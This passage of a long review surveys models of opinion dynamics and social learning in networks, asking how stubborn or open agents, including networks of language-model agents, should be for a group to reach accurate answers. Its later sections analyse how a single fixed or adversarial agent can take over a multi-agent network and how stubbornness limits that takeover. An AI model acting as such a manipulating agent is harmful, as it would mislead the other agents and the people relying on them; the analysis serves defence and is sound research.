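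Which equilibrium the agents reach depends partly on the random order in which they move. In one simulation, four agents all started with a self-confidence of 0.5. They ended at 0.67, 0.72, 0.43 and 0.71 with one order, and at about 0.44, 0.53, 0.04 and 0.52 with another. Both outcomes give the same influence weights and the same accuracy. Agent 3, the most central and least accurate, has the lowest self-confidence each time. Agent 2 has the highest because it is the least central, even though two other agents are more accurate.

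Worse equilibria exist when some agents are exactly equally accurate, which is unlikely among people but could easily happen among copies of one language model. Suppose two agents are tied as the most accurate and both ignore everyone else. The rest of the group then ends up with mixtures of these two agents' initial opinions, so every final opinion draws on at most two independent ones. If only one of the two opened up, it would end with the other's initial opinion, which is exactly as accurate as its own. It therefore neither gains nor loses by opening up, and random best replies eventually lead the group out of this equilibrium.

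### When discussion improves a finite group's average

Tian and colleagues ask when discussion makes the average opinion of a fixed group more accurate than it was initially. This can happen only if the agents differ in accuracy. It is then enough that more accurate agents have more influence, but no more than in proportion to their accuracy. For example, an agent with half the error variance of another should have between one and two times its influence. If influence instead falls as accuracy rises, discussion always makes the average less accurate.

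Three agents with error variances of 1, 2 and 3 illustrate the possibilities:

| Influence of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Variance of the group's average |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% (no discussion) | 0.67 |
| 55%, 27%, 18% (proportional to accuracy) | 0.55 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.69 |
| 18%, 27%, 55% | 1.07 |

The third line ranks the agents correctly but still does harm because it relies too heavily on the best one. Pilgrim and Becker (2024) also find, in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, that the link between accuracy and influence can be too strong, since even a group's most accurate member may be less accurate than the group's average estimate.

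Deferring to one expert therefore helps only if the expert is much more accurate than the group. Tian and colleagues' condition implies that giving one agent all the influence in a group of 100 improves on the plain average only if that agent's error variance is less than a hundredth of the members' mean error variance.

They also confirm that accuracy and position have to be considered together. Making persuadability proportional to error variance optimises the group's average if and only if the network is "democratic", meaning every agent has the same centrality. In other networks, a group whose accurate members are the hardest to persuade may still become less accurate through discussion.

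### Whether accurate people resist influence

People seem to follow part of the rule without instruction. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes in detail an experiment that Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar, and paid them for accuracy. Each network had 40 members, who gave an estimate and then twice saw their neighbours' average estimate and revised their own. In 13 decentralised networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, while in 13 centralised ones one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. The other 320 people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

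Participants with larger initial errors made larger revisions (a correlation of 0.41), partly because people who are far from the truth also tend to be far from their neighbours' average and have further to move. With that distance held constant, the correlation fell to 0.25 but remained clearly positive. In the decentralised networks, the average individual's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3% and the mean did not improve significantly.

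The mean improved most in groups where the accurate members had held most firmly to their estimates (a correlation of 0.71 across 59 group estimates). This is almost a matter of arithmetic, since a mean moves towards the truth when the people furthest from the truth move the most. The evidence that those people do move the most is more informative.

In the centralised networks, the accurate members' resistance made no detectable difference. The error of the mean estimate fell by 43% when the central person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Under the model, the central person should have been very persuadable, but the experimenters chose that person at random. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants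 and found that whether influence helps depends on the distribution of the initial estimates as well as the network's structure.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, turned the same tendency into a way of picking out accurate people. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 144 people, in groups of 12, answered six questions about Switzerland before and after learning the others' answers. For each person and question, they calculated what fraction of the distance to the group's answer the person had moved, on a logarithmic scale. They then averaged the initial estimates of those who had moved least, using several methods to select them:

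| Question | True value | Everyone | Those who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Swiss-Italian border (km) | 734 | 302 | 422 to 780 |
| Rapes registered in 2006 | 639 | 257 | 624 |
| Assaults registered in 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 | 3,881 to 7,699 |
| Inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 115 | 171 to 177 |

On the other two questions, the methods found no distinct group of resisters. With six questions and several selection methods, some improvements could be due to chance, but those on the border and population questions are large.

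In these data, the average of everyone's estimates was far too low on all four questions, so the errors did not cancel as the model assumes. Madirolas and de Polavieja tried a model in which people differ only in how noisy their estimates are, but it fitted badly. They suggest that people used different methods with different biases. For the border, some may have estimated the straight line between its ends, which is about 288 km, while others allowed for its winding shape. A rule based only on the variance of errors cannot correct a bias that most of the group shares.

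### Whether agents know their own accuracy

The main objection to matching openness to accuracy is that agents have to know how accurate they are relative to one another. If every agent underestimates its error variance by a factor of ten, the ratios stay the same and the mistake does no harm. It does harm when some agents misjudge their own accuracy more than others do.

Overconfidence reduces the network's accuracy much more than underconfidence does. If one of ten equally accurate and equally central agents believes its error variance is a tenth of the true figure and sets its persuadability accordingly, it gets 10/19 of the influence, and the effective sample size drops from 10 to 3.3. If it instead believes its error variance is ten times the true figure, it has almost no influence, and the effective sample size is still 9.2.

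An individual that listens to a group has a fair margin for error. If its error variance is $\sigma_i^2$ and that of the group's pooled opinion is $\sigma_g^2$, with independent errors, Pilgrim and Becker show that giving itself a weight $w$ improves its estimate whenever

$$\sigma_i^2 > \frac{1-w}{1+w}\,\sigma_g^2.$$

An expert with a quarter of the group's error variance should ideally give itself a weight of 0.8, but it gains accuracy from listening at any weight between 0.6 and 1. It loses accuracy only if it seriously underrates itself, for instance by giving the group equal weight. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six earlier experiments and found that even the most accurate participants were more likely to improve than to get worse. They judged each person's accuracy by their answers to other questions, so that a lucky first guess would not count as expertise.

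People's stated confidence is a poorer guide to their accuracy than how much they resist changing their estimates. Participants in the Swiss experiment rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and these ratings explained only 3% of the variation in how far they moved. Selecting the most confident participants did not improve the group's estimate on any of the six questions. Resistance was not a fixed trait either, since largely different people resisted on different questions. An agent may therefore need to judge its accuracy on each question and set its persuadability accordingly, rather than keep one persuadability for all questions.

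In Wynn and colleagues' debates, language models tended to abandon right answers. This gives some reason to doubt that their persuadability matches their errors, since if it did, they should mostly have switched from wrong answers to right ones. The evidence is indirect, though. When many agents start out right, more of them can switch to a wrong answer, and an agent may also give way even though it has good grounds for its own answer.

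The operator of a network of AI agents can estimate each agent's error variance by testing it on similar questions with known answers, and can calculate centralities from the wiring, without relying on the agents' self-knowledge. If the agents are copies of one model with the same information, their accuracy should be about equal, so the operator only needs to correct for position. An operator who cannot control how persuadable the agents are can instead use the same formula to choose the wiring, making each agent's centrality proportional to $z_i/\sigma_i^2$. Tian and colleagues propose something similar for human panels, where a moderator would infer each member's persuadability from successive estimates and assign more or fewer links accordingly.

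## The case for some stubbornness while evidence is still coming in

Golub and Jackson's theorem and the formula of Baković and colleagues both assume that the initial opinions contain all the evidence there is. Many groups keep collecting evidence while they talk, and their members' beliefs affect what they find out. If everyone gives up on a good option after a few bad results, nobody collects the results that would have corrected the mistake. An agent that is slow to abandon an unpopular option can therefore help the others, even if its behaviour looks unreasonable.

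### One persistent agent is enough

Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, devised the model that most of this work uses. One of their examples is farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. In each period, every agent picks the option that looks best to it, sees its own result and its neighbours' choices and results, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Unlike DeGroot's agents, who share opinions, these agents share results.

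In a connected society, everyone does equally well in the long run. An agent that keeps using an option learns how good it really is. Its observers learn this too and would switch if their own options were worse, so no observer can do permanently worse than the agent it observes. The same holds along any chain of observers. So if a single agent sticks with the best option forever, everyone ends up with that option or an equally good one.

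The group can fail only if every agent gives up on the best option at some point. Suppose $k$ agents have no neighbours in common and each has at least a $\lambda$ chance of never giving up. Bala and Goyal prove that the group then fails with probability at most $(1-\lambda)^k$. With 20 such agents and $\lambda = 0.2$, this upper bound is about 1.2%.

The agents need separate neighbourhoods because shared bad luck can make all of them give up on a better option at once. In Bala and Goyal's main example, infinitely many agents stand in a line. Each sees its own results, those of the agents on either side, and those of five agents whom everybody watches, the "Royal Family". All are mildly optimistic about a new option, which is better than the old one. If the new option succeeds 60% of the time, there is a 1% chance that all five royals fail in the first period. Everyone then sees five failures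 and at most three successes, and drops the option forever, although most of the infinitely many agents who tried it succeeded. Without the royals, the society is certain to learn that the new option is better.

In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues tested people in three large networks, including one of this kind, and found it more likely than the other two to sustain a wrong consensus. But each participant got only one private signal, so the experiment is closer to the earlier setting, where the evidence is fixed.

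### Why denser networks can be wrong more often

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the model to scientists. He begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. Doctors know the old treatment well, and using it again provides no evidence about the new one. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems better, so only two of them, C and D, try the new one. The new treatment is better, but C and D both get slightly discouraging results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 2/3.

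| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | Belief after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Now nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it again and the mistake is permanent. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If D had not heard about C's result, D's belief would have fallen only to about 0.56, and D would have run another trial. D would also have run another trial after hearing both results if D's initial belief had been 0.70 instead of 0.66.

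Zollman then simulated larger groups with random initial beliefs, running each setting 10,000 times. He compared three networks: a ring, where everyone has two neighbours; a wheel, a ring with one member whom everyone can see; and a complete network, where everyone can see everyone else. Groups in the ring found the better option most often and groups in the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six agents. The best predictor of failure was density, the share of possible links that exist. After unlucky results, about four times as many agents changed their minds in the complete six-agent network as in the most reliable one.

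In Golub and Jackson's setting, the complete network performs best, and the danger is unequal influence. Zollman found no correlation between reliability and how unequally the links were distributed. His agents do worse because they all see the same unlucky results at the same time.

One can work out how much a confident agent helps in the complete network. Since everyone there has the same results, the agent that started out most confident in the new option is the last to give up. Let $p$ be its initial belief. The group fails only if misleading evidence outweighs that agent's initial odds of $p/(1-p)$. Evidence that favours a false hypothesis by a factor of $k$ or more turns up with probability at most $1/k$, no matter how long one goes on testing. So if the new option is better and $p$ is above 1/2,

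$$P(\text{the group gives it up}) \le \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If one agent starts with a belief of 0.9 that the new option is better, the risk that the whole group wrongly gives up on it stays below about 11%. With a belief of 0.99, the risk stays below about 1%. If the new option is worse, that agent eventually finds out, and the group has lost only time.

### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman's result depends on the problem being very hard. In the standard version of his simulations, the two options succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, and each agent makes 1,000 attempts per round. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied these numbers. With ten agents, the ring's advantage over the complete network was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

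The effect shrinks as the better option's advantage grows, because fewer batches of results are misleading. When the better option succeeds 50.1% of the time, about 47% of batches make it look worse than the other. That falls to about 26% at 51% and about 6% at 52.5%. Larger batches and larger groups also shrink the effect, because both give the agents more data. With 100 agents at 50.1%, the complete network was right in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977, so few people would think the extra accuracy worth the wait. (Averaging the bound above over random initial beliefs gives a failure rate of about 1% for 100 agents, close to the complete network's 0.88% in the simulation.)

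Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network beat the ring in accuracy in this model, so they question how widely the effect applies. They also find it odd that agents should share less data just when good data are scarce. They would rather make agents more stubborn or have them explore more, since such agents keep testing both options while still using everyone's results. Their simulations of a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman support this. In that model, agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring did better when agents did this 5% of the time, but the complete network did better when they did it 35% of the time.

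### Strong initial views, and too much of them

Zollman studied strong initial views in 2010, in a version where agents know neither option's success rate. An agent's belief about an option works like an imaginary record of past successes and failures, and the longer the record, the harder the belief is to shift. Suppose an agent expects an option to succeed half the time, then sees 480 successes in 1,000 attempts. If its belief rests on four imaginary attempts, its estimate drops to 0.480. With 4,000, it drops only to 0.496.

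With short records, of up to four successes and four failures per option, Zollman's rings were again more reliable than his complete networks. He then tried longer records with groups of seven agents. When the records ran to around 3,000 successes and failures, the type of network hardly mattered. At around 7,000, the complete network was the most reliable and the ring the least, because many rings had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Either limited communication or strong initial views could keep both options under consideration for long enough, but the two together often prevented agreement in the time available. Zollman concluded that a group needs "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends.

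Strong initial views of this kind lose weight as evidence accumulates, unlike stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen sense. A record of 4,000 imaginary attempts makes up 80% of an agent's evidence after 1,000 real attempts but only 4% after 100,000. A permanently stubborn agent would still give its initial view the same weight after 100,000 attempts, which would keep it from reaching the truth.

Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. The idea was right, but it didn't regain support until the 1980s. A single case can't show whether more dogmatic researchers would have served medicine better overall, since dogmatism also makes researchers hold on to bad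 ideas for longer.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the argument to many other mechanisms, including people's inertia, noise in communication and sparse networks. If that is right, a group that already has one source of lasting disagreement may not need another.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias, the tendency to trust evidence that fits one's beliefs and to resist evidence that does not, is another way of being hard to persuade. Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, add it to Zollman's model. An agent always accepts its own results. When another agent reports results, it works out the probability $\lambda$ that it would have given to exactly those results, and accepts them with probability

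$$P_{\text{accept}} = \lambda^t,$$

where $t$ measures the strength of the bias. For results with $\lambda = 0.1$, the chance of acceptance is 0.56 at $t = 0.25$, 0.32 at $t = 0.5$ and just under 0.18 at $t = 0.75$. At $t = 0$ the agent accepts everything.

In simulations of 1,000 groups per setting, groups with more bias settled on the better option more often. Their agents took longer to give up that option if they favoured it, so the group kept collecting data on it. Groups with more bias also took longer to agree. Without bias, every group reached consensus within 10,000 rounds, but at $t = 0.75$ some had not done so after 30,000.

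It's not obvious that the bias itself improves accuracy. Even an agent with no firm expectations gives each possible number of successes in 1,000 attempts a probability of only about one in a thousand, so at $t = 0.5$ it accepts only about 3% of what the others report. For much of the early discussion, these agents are close to working alone, which Zollman had already found to be helpful. However, in their original 2024 study, Gabriel and O'Connor also tested a cruder rule, where agents consider only which option a result favours and how likely they think that option is to be better. Those agents accept far more of what they hear, and bias improved their groups' accuracy too.

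The benefit of stubbornness depends on agents having some chance of accepting every result. When Gabriel and O'Connor made agents reject all results below a fixed probability, some groups split permanently into camps that could no longer learn from each other. Zollman reports a similar fragility in a model of biased scientists. They can do better than unbiased ones, but small changes in their social structure can turn excellent communities into "abysmal" ones.

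### When evidence arrives whatever the agents believe

Everything so far turns on agents having to choose an option in order to learn about it. If evidence reaches them whatever they believe, they can be much more open. Jadbabaie, Molavi, Sandroni and Tahbaz-Salehi (2012), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, four researchers writing about people, study agents that receive a new private signal in every round. Agent $i$'s belief $\mu_i$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world, and it follows

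$$\mu_i(t+1) = a_{ii}\,B_i(t+1) + \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\,\mu_j(t).$$

Here $B_i$ is the belief the agent gets by applying Bayes' rule to its current belief and its new signal, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1, as in DeGroot's model. Every agent learns the truth if the network is strongly connected, every $a_{ii}$ is above zero, at least one agent initially gives the true state some probability, and each false state can be distinguished from the true one by some agent's signals, though not necessarily the same agent's for every false state.

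Agents can put arbitrarily little weight on their own evidence and still converge to the truth as a group. Exchanging opinions doesn't change their average belief in the true state, weighted by DeGroot influence, because $s = sT$ in the DeGroot model. Signals raise this average on average, because signals that fit the truth come up more often than an uncertain agent expects. A weight of 0.01 therefore gets the group to the truth as surely as a weight of 0.5, though it takes longer. Even a star network converges to the truth here, without having to grow. The hub's initial error strongly influences the early discussion, but the evidence eventually outweighs it.

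Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, ask how many agents have to look for evidence at all. In their model a truth-seeker moves part of the way to the true value $T$ in each round and otherwise averages opinions like everyone else:

$$x_i(t+1) = c_i\,T + (1-c_i)\,(\text{average of the opinions } i \text{ listens to}).$$

Hegselmann and Krause prove that a group in which every agent has some pull towards the truth, however weak, reaches consensus on it under fairly mild conditions. They also prove that a single truth-seeker can sometimes lead all the others there, even if the others have no such pull ($c_i = 0$). The pull works like attention to an agent whose opinion is fixed at the truth, so the theorem that a lone fixed agent steers everyone also applies here.

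A tiny share of truth-seekers may be enough for a group to converge on the truth, but the smaller the share, the slower the convergence. If everyone listens equally to everyone, a share $q$ of truth-seekers, each with pull $c$ toward the truth, reduces the average opinion's distance from the truth by a fraction $qc$ per round. In a group of 100, halving that distance takes about 693 rounds with one truth-seeker whose pull is 0.1, and about 69 rounds with ten.

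Hegselmann and Krause's agents listen only to opinions close to their own, which can make a strong pull toward the truth worse than a weak one. Suppose all agents start at 0.5, the truth is 0.9, half of the agents are truth-seekers, and nobody listens to opinions more than 0.2 away. With a pull of 0.1, the truth-seekers are never more than 0.04 ahead of the others, so the others keep listening and everyone converges on the truth. With a pull of 0.6, the truth-seekers jump to 0.74 in the first round, which is too far away for the others to listen to them, so the others stay at 0.5 forever.

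In both models the evidence is right on average. If all the signals are biased in the same direction, or the truth-seekers are all drawn to the same wrong value, the group will converge on the wrong answer just as reliably.

A member who works out the right answer can also correct the group. Friedkin and Bullo (2017), in *How Truth Wins in Opinion Dynamics along Issue Sequences*, apply the Friedkin-Johnsen model to groups of people who face a series of problems with right answers. In classic experiments, some such groups adopted the right answer and others abandoned it. Friedkin and Bullo argue that the model largely explains both outcomes.

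A small example shows how stubbornness can help. Three people each divide their attention equally among all three. One is right (an opinion of 1) and the other two are wrong (0). If all are equally stubborn, their average stays at 1/3. If the one who is right never budges and the others are completely open, everyone ends at 1. If the others have a stubbornness of 0.2, they reach only about 0.57. The group gets closer to the truth when the people who are right are harder to move than the people who are wrong, which is the previous section's rule again. Over a series of problems, the group can learn who tends to be right. Members can give more weight to someone who was right last time, and someone who keeps being right has reason to give way less.

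### Language models searching together

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) gave groups of language-model agents a search task that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had designed for people. Each group of 16 agents searched for the highest point of a hidden landscape on a 101 by 101 grid. In each of 15 rounds, an agent picked a cell, learned its payoff, and saw the full history of three neighbours. All the agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that is well behind the best of late 2026. The paper compares them with the human data and with two simple statistical programs, which estimate the landscape from the same information and weigh high expected payoffs against unexplored areas.

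| | Choices close to a neighbour's last choice | Average distance between agents in the last round | Games in which someone came within a point of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, standard prompt | 77% | 2–3 cells | 25–54% |
| Language model, told to start at random | 86% | 2–3 cells | 62–76% |
| Statistical programs | 74–75% | 2–3 cells | 91–99% |
| People | 54% | 10 cells | not comparable |

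The people searched different landscapes, so their payoffs are on a different scale. The language models copied more than people did and ended up much closer together, which looks like the premature agreement Zollman warned about. But copying can't be the whole problem, because the statistical programs copied nearly as much as the language models, converged just as tightly and did far better.

The programs copied more selectively. Among them, agents that copied more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.69 among people and 0.25 among language models with the standard prompt. But an agent counts as copying whenever it lands within three cells of a neighbour's last choice, so once a group has gathered around one peak, an agent that repeats its own choice also counts as copying. Some of the programs' high correlation may only mean that they found the peak early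 and rightly stayed there.

The language models made their worst mistake on their first choice, when they had nothing to copy yet. With the standard prompt, 7,677 of 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the grid, so sixteen agents learned only what one could have learned alone. Adding a sentence that told them to make their first choice at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, while the choice among eight networks changed it by less than 3 points.

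Slowing the spread of information did not help, even on the most rugged landscapes. All eight networks had the same number of links but differed in the average number of steps between agents. Groups in networks with shorter paths earned slightly more, both for the statistical programs and for the language models that started at random. Mason and Watts had found the same with people. This does not refute Zollman, because the experiment did not vary density and payoffs on the grid are exact. One visit shows what a cell is worth, so a run of bad luck cannot turn the group against a good one. Agents can still settle too early on a minor peak, but 15 rounds leave little time for slow exploration to help.

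Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews experiments with people in which dense networks did best on easy problems and sparser ones on hard problems, as well as work with language models that favours moderately sparse networks. It also cites research by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic in which networks that spread information quickly did best when agents followed the majority, which preserves some diversity, and worse when agents rushed to copy the best solution they could see. This suggests that the right amount of resistance depends on how quickly information spreads through the network.

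Language models may also need a push to keep testing. He and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which found that models did not reliably explore in choices like Zollman's unless the prompt helped them to. Those models are old by now, but an operator who worries about this can assign a few agents to the unpopular option for a fixed number of trials and let everyone see the results, which Zollman's scientists could not do. The group then gets the evidence it needs without any agent having to believe anything more firmly than the data warrant.

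## The case for stubbornness as protection against an agent that never changes its mind

A persistent agent helps the group when it is right, or when it keeps collecting evidence that the others would have missed. But a persistent agent that is wrong, perhaps because it is faulty or an attacker controls it, can persuade all the others just as effectively, and agents with no stubbornness have no defence against it.

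### One fixed agent among open ones

A lone fixed agent brings all the others to its own opinion if they follow DeGroot's rule and a chain of attention leads from each of them to the fixed agent. Let $L$ be the number of steps within which all of them can reach the fixed agent, and $w$ the smallest share of attention that any agent gives to an agent it reads.

After $L$ rounds, each opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones. To find the weights, one follows attention backwards for $L$ steps, from an agent to one that it reads, then to one that this agent reads, and so on, multiplying the shares along the way. A path that arrives at the fixed agent stays there, because the fixed agent reads only itself. Every agent has at least one path that arrives within $L$ steps, so the fixed agent's opinion makes up at least $w^L$ of every opinion. All the other initial opinions together make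 up at most $1-w^L$. The next $L$ rounds shrink this remainder by at least the same factor, so after $kL$ rounds it is at most

$$(1-w^L)^k,$$

which goes to zero as $k$ grows. Everyone ends with the fixed agent's opinion.

*Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) uses this result to show how fragile Golub and Jackson's theorem is. A single bot that ignores the rule has all the influence, however many people follow the rule. A larger network only takes longer to converge on the bot's opinion. In a complete network of 11 agents, where the open agents weight everyone equally, they halve their distance from the fixed agent's opinion in about 7 rounds. With 1,001 agents, they need nearly 700 rounds.

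Open agents are just as defenceless against a small systematic misreading. If every agent reads its neighbours' opinions as 0.01 higher than they are, DeGroot's rule raises everyone's opinion by 0.01 per round forever. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the group's average would level off 0.09 above where it started.

### Forceful agents and rival fixed agents

Few people ignore everyone else completely. In *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009) study "forceful" agents, such as media outlets and political leaders, who influence others much more than others influence them but occasionally listen. Agents meet in pairs at random. When two ordinary agents meet, both move to the midpoint of their opinions, whereas a forceful agent can pull the other towards its own opinion without moving. The group still reaches consensus, but the opinion it settles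 on depends on the order of the meetings. In the model, the truth is the average of all initial opinions, so any influence beyond an equal share is a source of misinformation.

A forceful agent has much less influence if it moves even occasionally. Suppose that every pair of agents meets equally often and all moves are halfway, but the forceful agent moves in only a fraction $q$ of the exchanges in which its partner moves. Its expected influence is then $1/q$ times that of an ordinary agent. Among 101 agents, a forceful agent has about 9% of the influence if it moves one time in ten, and half if it moves one time in a hundred. Among 10,001 agents, its share at $q = 0.1$ is only 0.1%.

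Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that misinformation disappears in large, well-connected societies if forceful agents are limited in number and none of them directly reaches a sizeable part of the society. The worst case is a society of loosely linked clusters, where forceful agents hear mainly from people whose opinions came from those same agents. Influence can also pass through a forceful agent to its sources. If the agent is the only link between a small group that informs it and the rest of society, every member of that group has the same excess influence, including those who never meet the agent.

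When several agents never listen and disagree with one another, the others may never settle. Under DeGroot's rule, they usually settle somewhere in between. But Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, prove that opinions keep fluctuating if agents meet in random pairs. Suppose an open agent keeps meeting two fixed agents, one at 0 and one at 1, with equal probability, and each time moves halfway toward whichever one it meets. Meeting the agent at 0 puts it between 0 and 0.5, and meeting the agent at 1 puts it between 0.5 and 1. In the long run, it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

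The agents' *expected* opinions do settle, each at a weighted average of the neighbours' expected opinions. These averages depend only on what the fixed agents believe. The open agents' initial evidence has no lasting effect, so two camps of fixed agents can make a group lose that information as completely as one camp can.

### How stubbornness limits a takeover

Abedini and colleagues use their version of the Friedkin-Johnsen formula, with stubbornness $\gamma$ and inertia $\alpha$, to work out how far stubbornness protects a group. Once an agent that started at $s$ has settled at $b$, its opinion is the same before and after each round. If the opinions it reads average $P$, the formula then gives

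$$b = (1-\psi)\,s + \psi P, \qquad \psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}.$$

The effective peer pull $\psi$ is the weight of other agents' opinions in an agent's final opinion. Without stubbornness, $\psi$ is 1 regardless of inertia. But inertia strengthens existing stubbornness, because it reduces the weight of what the agent hears in each round without reducing the weight of its initial opinion. At a stubbornness of 0.1, raising inertia from 0 to 0.9 lowers $\psi$ from 0.90 to 0.47.

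How much influence the attacker gets depends on its position. From the hub of a star, it supplies all that the leaves hear, so its share of their final opinions is exactly $\psi$. In a complete network, where each honest agent gives the attacker a share $w$ of its attention, the attacker's share $h$ of the honest agents' average opinion must satisfy

$$h = \psi\bigl[w + (1-w)h\bigr], \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{w\psi}{1-(1-w)\psi}.$$

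A leaf has the least influence, since it can reach the other leaves only through an honest hub.

Abedini and colleagues call it a takeover when the attacker's initial opinion makes up more than half of the average final opinion of *all* agents. The attacker's own opinion counts towards that average, so in a group of six it is enough if the honest agents' average comes 40% from the attacker. If agents divide their attention equally among those they read, a takeover requires an effective peer pull above these levels:

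| Attacker's position | 6 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Anywhere in a complete network | 0.77 | 0.990 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.87 | 0.995 |

Without inertia, six agents in a complete network need a stubbornness of at least 0.23 to prevent a takeover, while a hundred need only about 0.01. In a star network with the attacker at the hub, adding leaves hardly helps. Even in a very large star, the leaves must give at least half the weight to their own initial opinions.

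A complete network's size no longer protects it if the attacker is persuasive enough to keep a fixed share of every agent's attention. With a fifth of that attention and $\psi = 0.9$, the attacker accounts for about 64% of the final average, however many agents there are.

Abedini and colleagues confirm the ranking of the three positions in experiments with language models. They prefer to combine moderate stubbornness with trust scores that reduce the weight of unreliable agents, rather than rely on stubbornness alone, which keeps agents from agreeing and gives extra influence to honest but incompetent ones.

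### The best middle level

Preventing a takeover is a different aim from being accurate. Suppose that ten honest agents and one adversary form a complete network and weight all eleven opinions equally, their own included. The true value is 0, the honest agents' initial errors are independent with variance 1, and the adversary always says 2, which is two standard deviations off. Let $g$ be the honest agents' stubbornness, $w = 1/11$ the weight on each opinion and $\bar e$ the honest agents' average initial error. Their average final opinion $m$ then satisfies

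$$m = g\,\bar e + (1-g)\bigl[2w + (1-w)m\bigr].$$

Solving for $m$ gives

$$m = (1-A)\,\bar e + 2A, \qquad A = \frac{(1-g)w}{g+(1-g)w},$$

where $A$ is the adversary's share. Each honest agent ends at $m$ plus $g$ times the difference between its own initial error and $\bar e$. Its expected squared error is therefore

$$4A^2 + \frac{(1-A)^2}{10} + 0.9\,g^2.$$

The three terms measure the adversary's influence, the error in the honest agents' pooled evidence, and how much each agent loses by keeping its own opinion.

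| Stubbornness | Adversary's share | Squared error of an honest agent | The same with no adversary | Squared error of the honest agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 27% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.34 | 15% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The best level of stubbornness is about 0.34. Complete openness is four times as bad as ignoring everyone, although it would be ideal if all eleven agents were honest. The best level also depends on how likely an attack is. If an adversary joins only one discussion in twenty, and the ten honest agents otherwise talk among themselves, it falls to about 0.14.

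When only the honest agents' average opinion matters, they gain little from talking to each other. That average has an error of 0.10 if no agent listens to any other, and no amount of communication brings it below 0.098. An operator who can't tell which agent is the adversary could average all eleven initial opinions and get an error of 0.12.

These figures also assume that the discussion goes on until opinions stop changing, and stubbornness mainly protects agents in long discussions. After one round, completely open agents all hold the average of the eleven initial opinions, so their error is 0.12. It rises to 0.19 after two rounds and 1.5 after ten. Agents with a stubbornness of 0.34 have an error of 0.22 after two rounds, so they would do slightly worse than open agents in a debate with the usual two revisions.

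Ballotta, Como and colleagues (2022), in *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?*, find a similar middle level for networks of devices such as sensors and autonomous cars. They call stubbornness "competition" and measure how far the regular agents end up from the average of their own initial observations. They prove that if the observations are uncorrelated, the best stubbornness lies strictly between 0 and 1. It was between 0.1 and 0.2 in many of their numerical tests, partly because most of their networks had about 100 agents. In the complete network above, increasing the number of honest agents from ten to a hundred would lower the best level to about 0.13.

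The best level of stubbornness rises as the misbehaviour gets more extreme. In the example, an adversary five standard deviations off would raise it from 0.34 to about 0.53. Ballotta and colleagues also found that it rises faster when two misbehaving agents are neighbours of the same regular agent, which then hears little else. But their misbehaving agents only repeat a constant opinion with some noise added. An attacker could instead adapt its opinion to what the other agents say, a case the researchers leave to later work.

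### Ignoring small gaps and discarding extreme opinions

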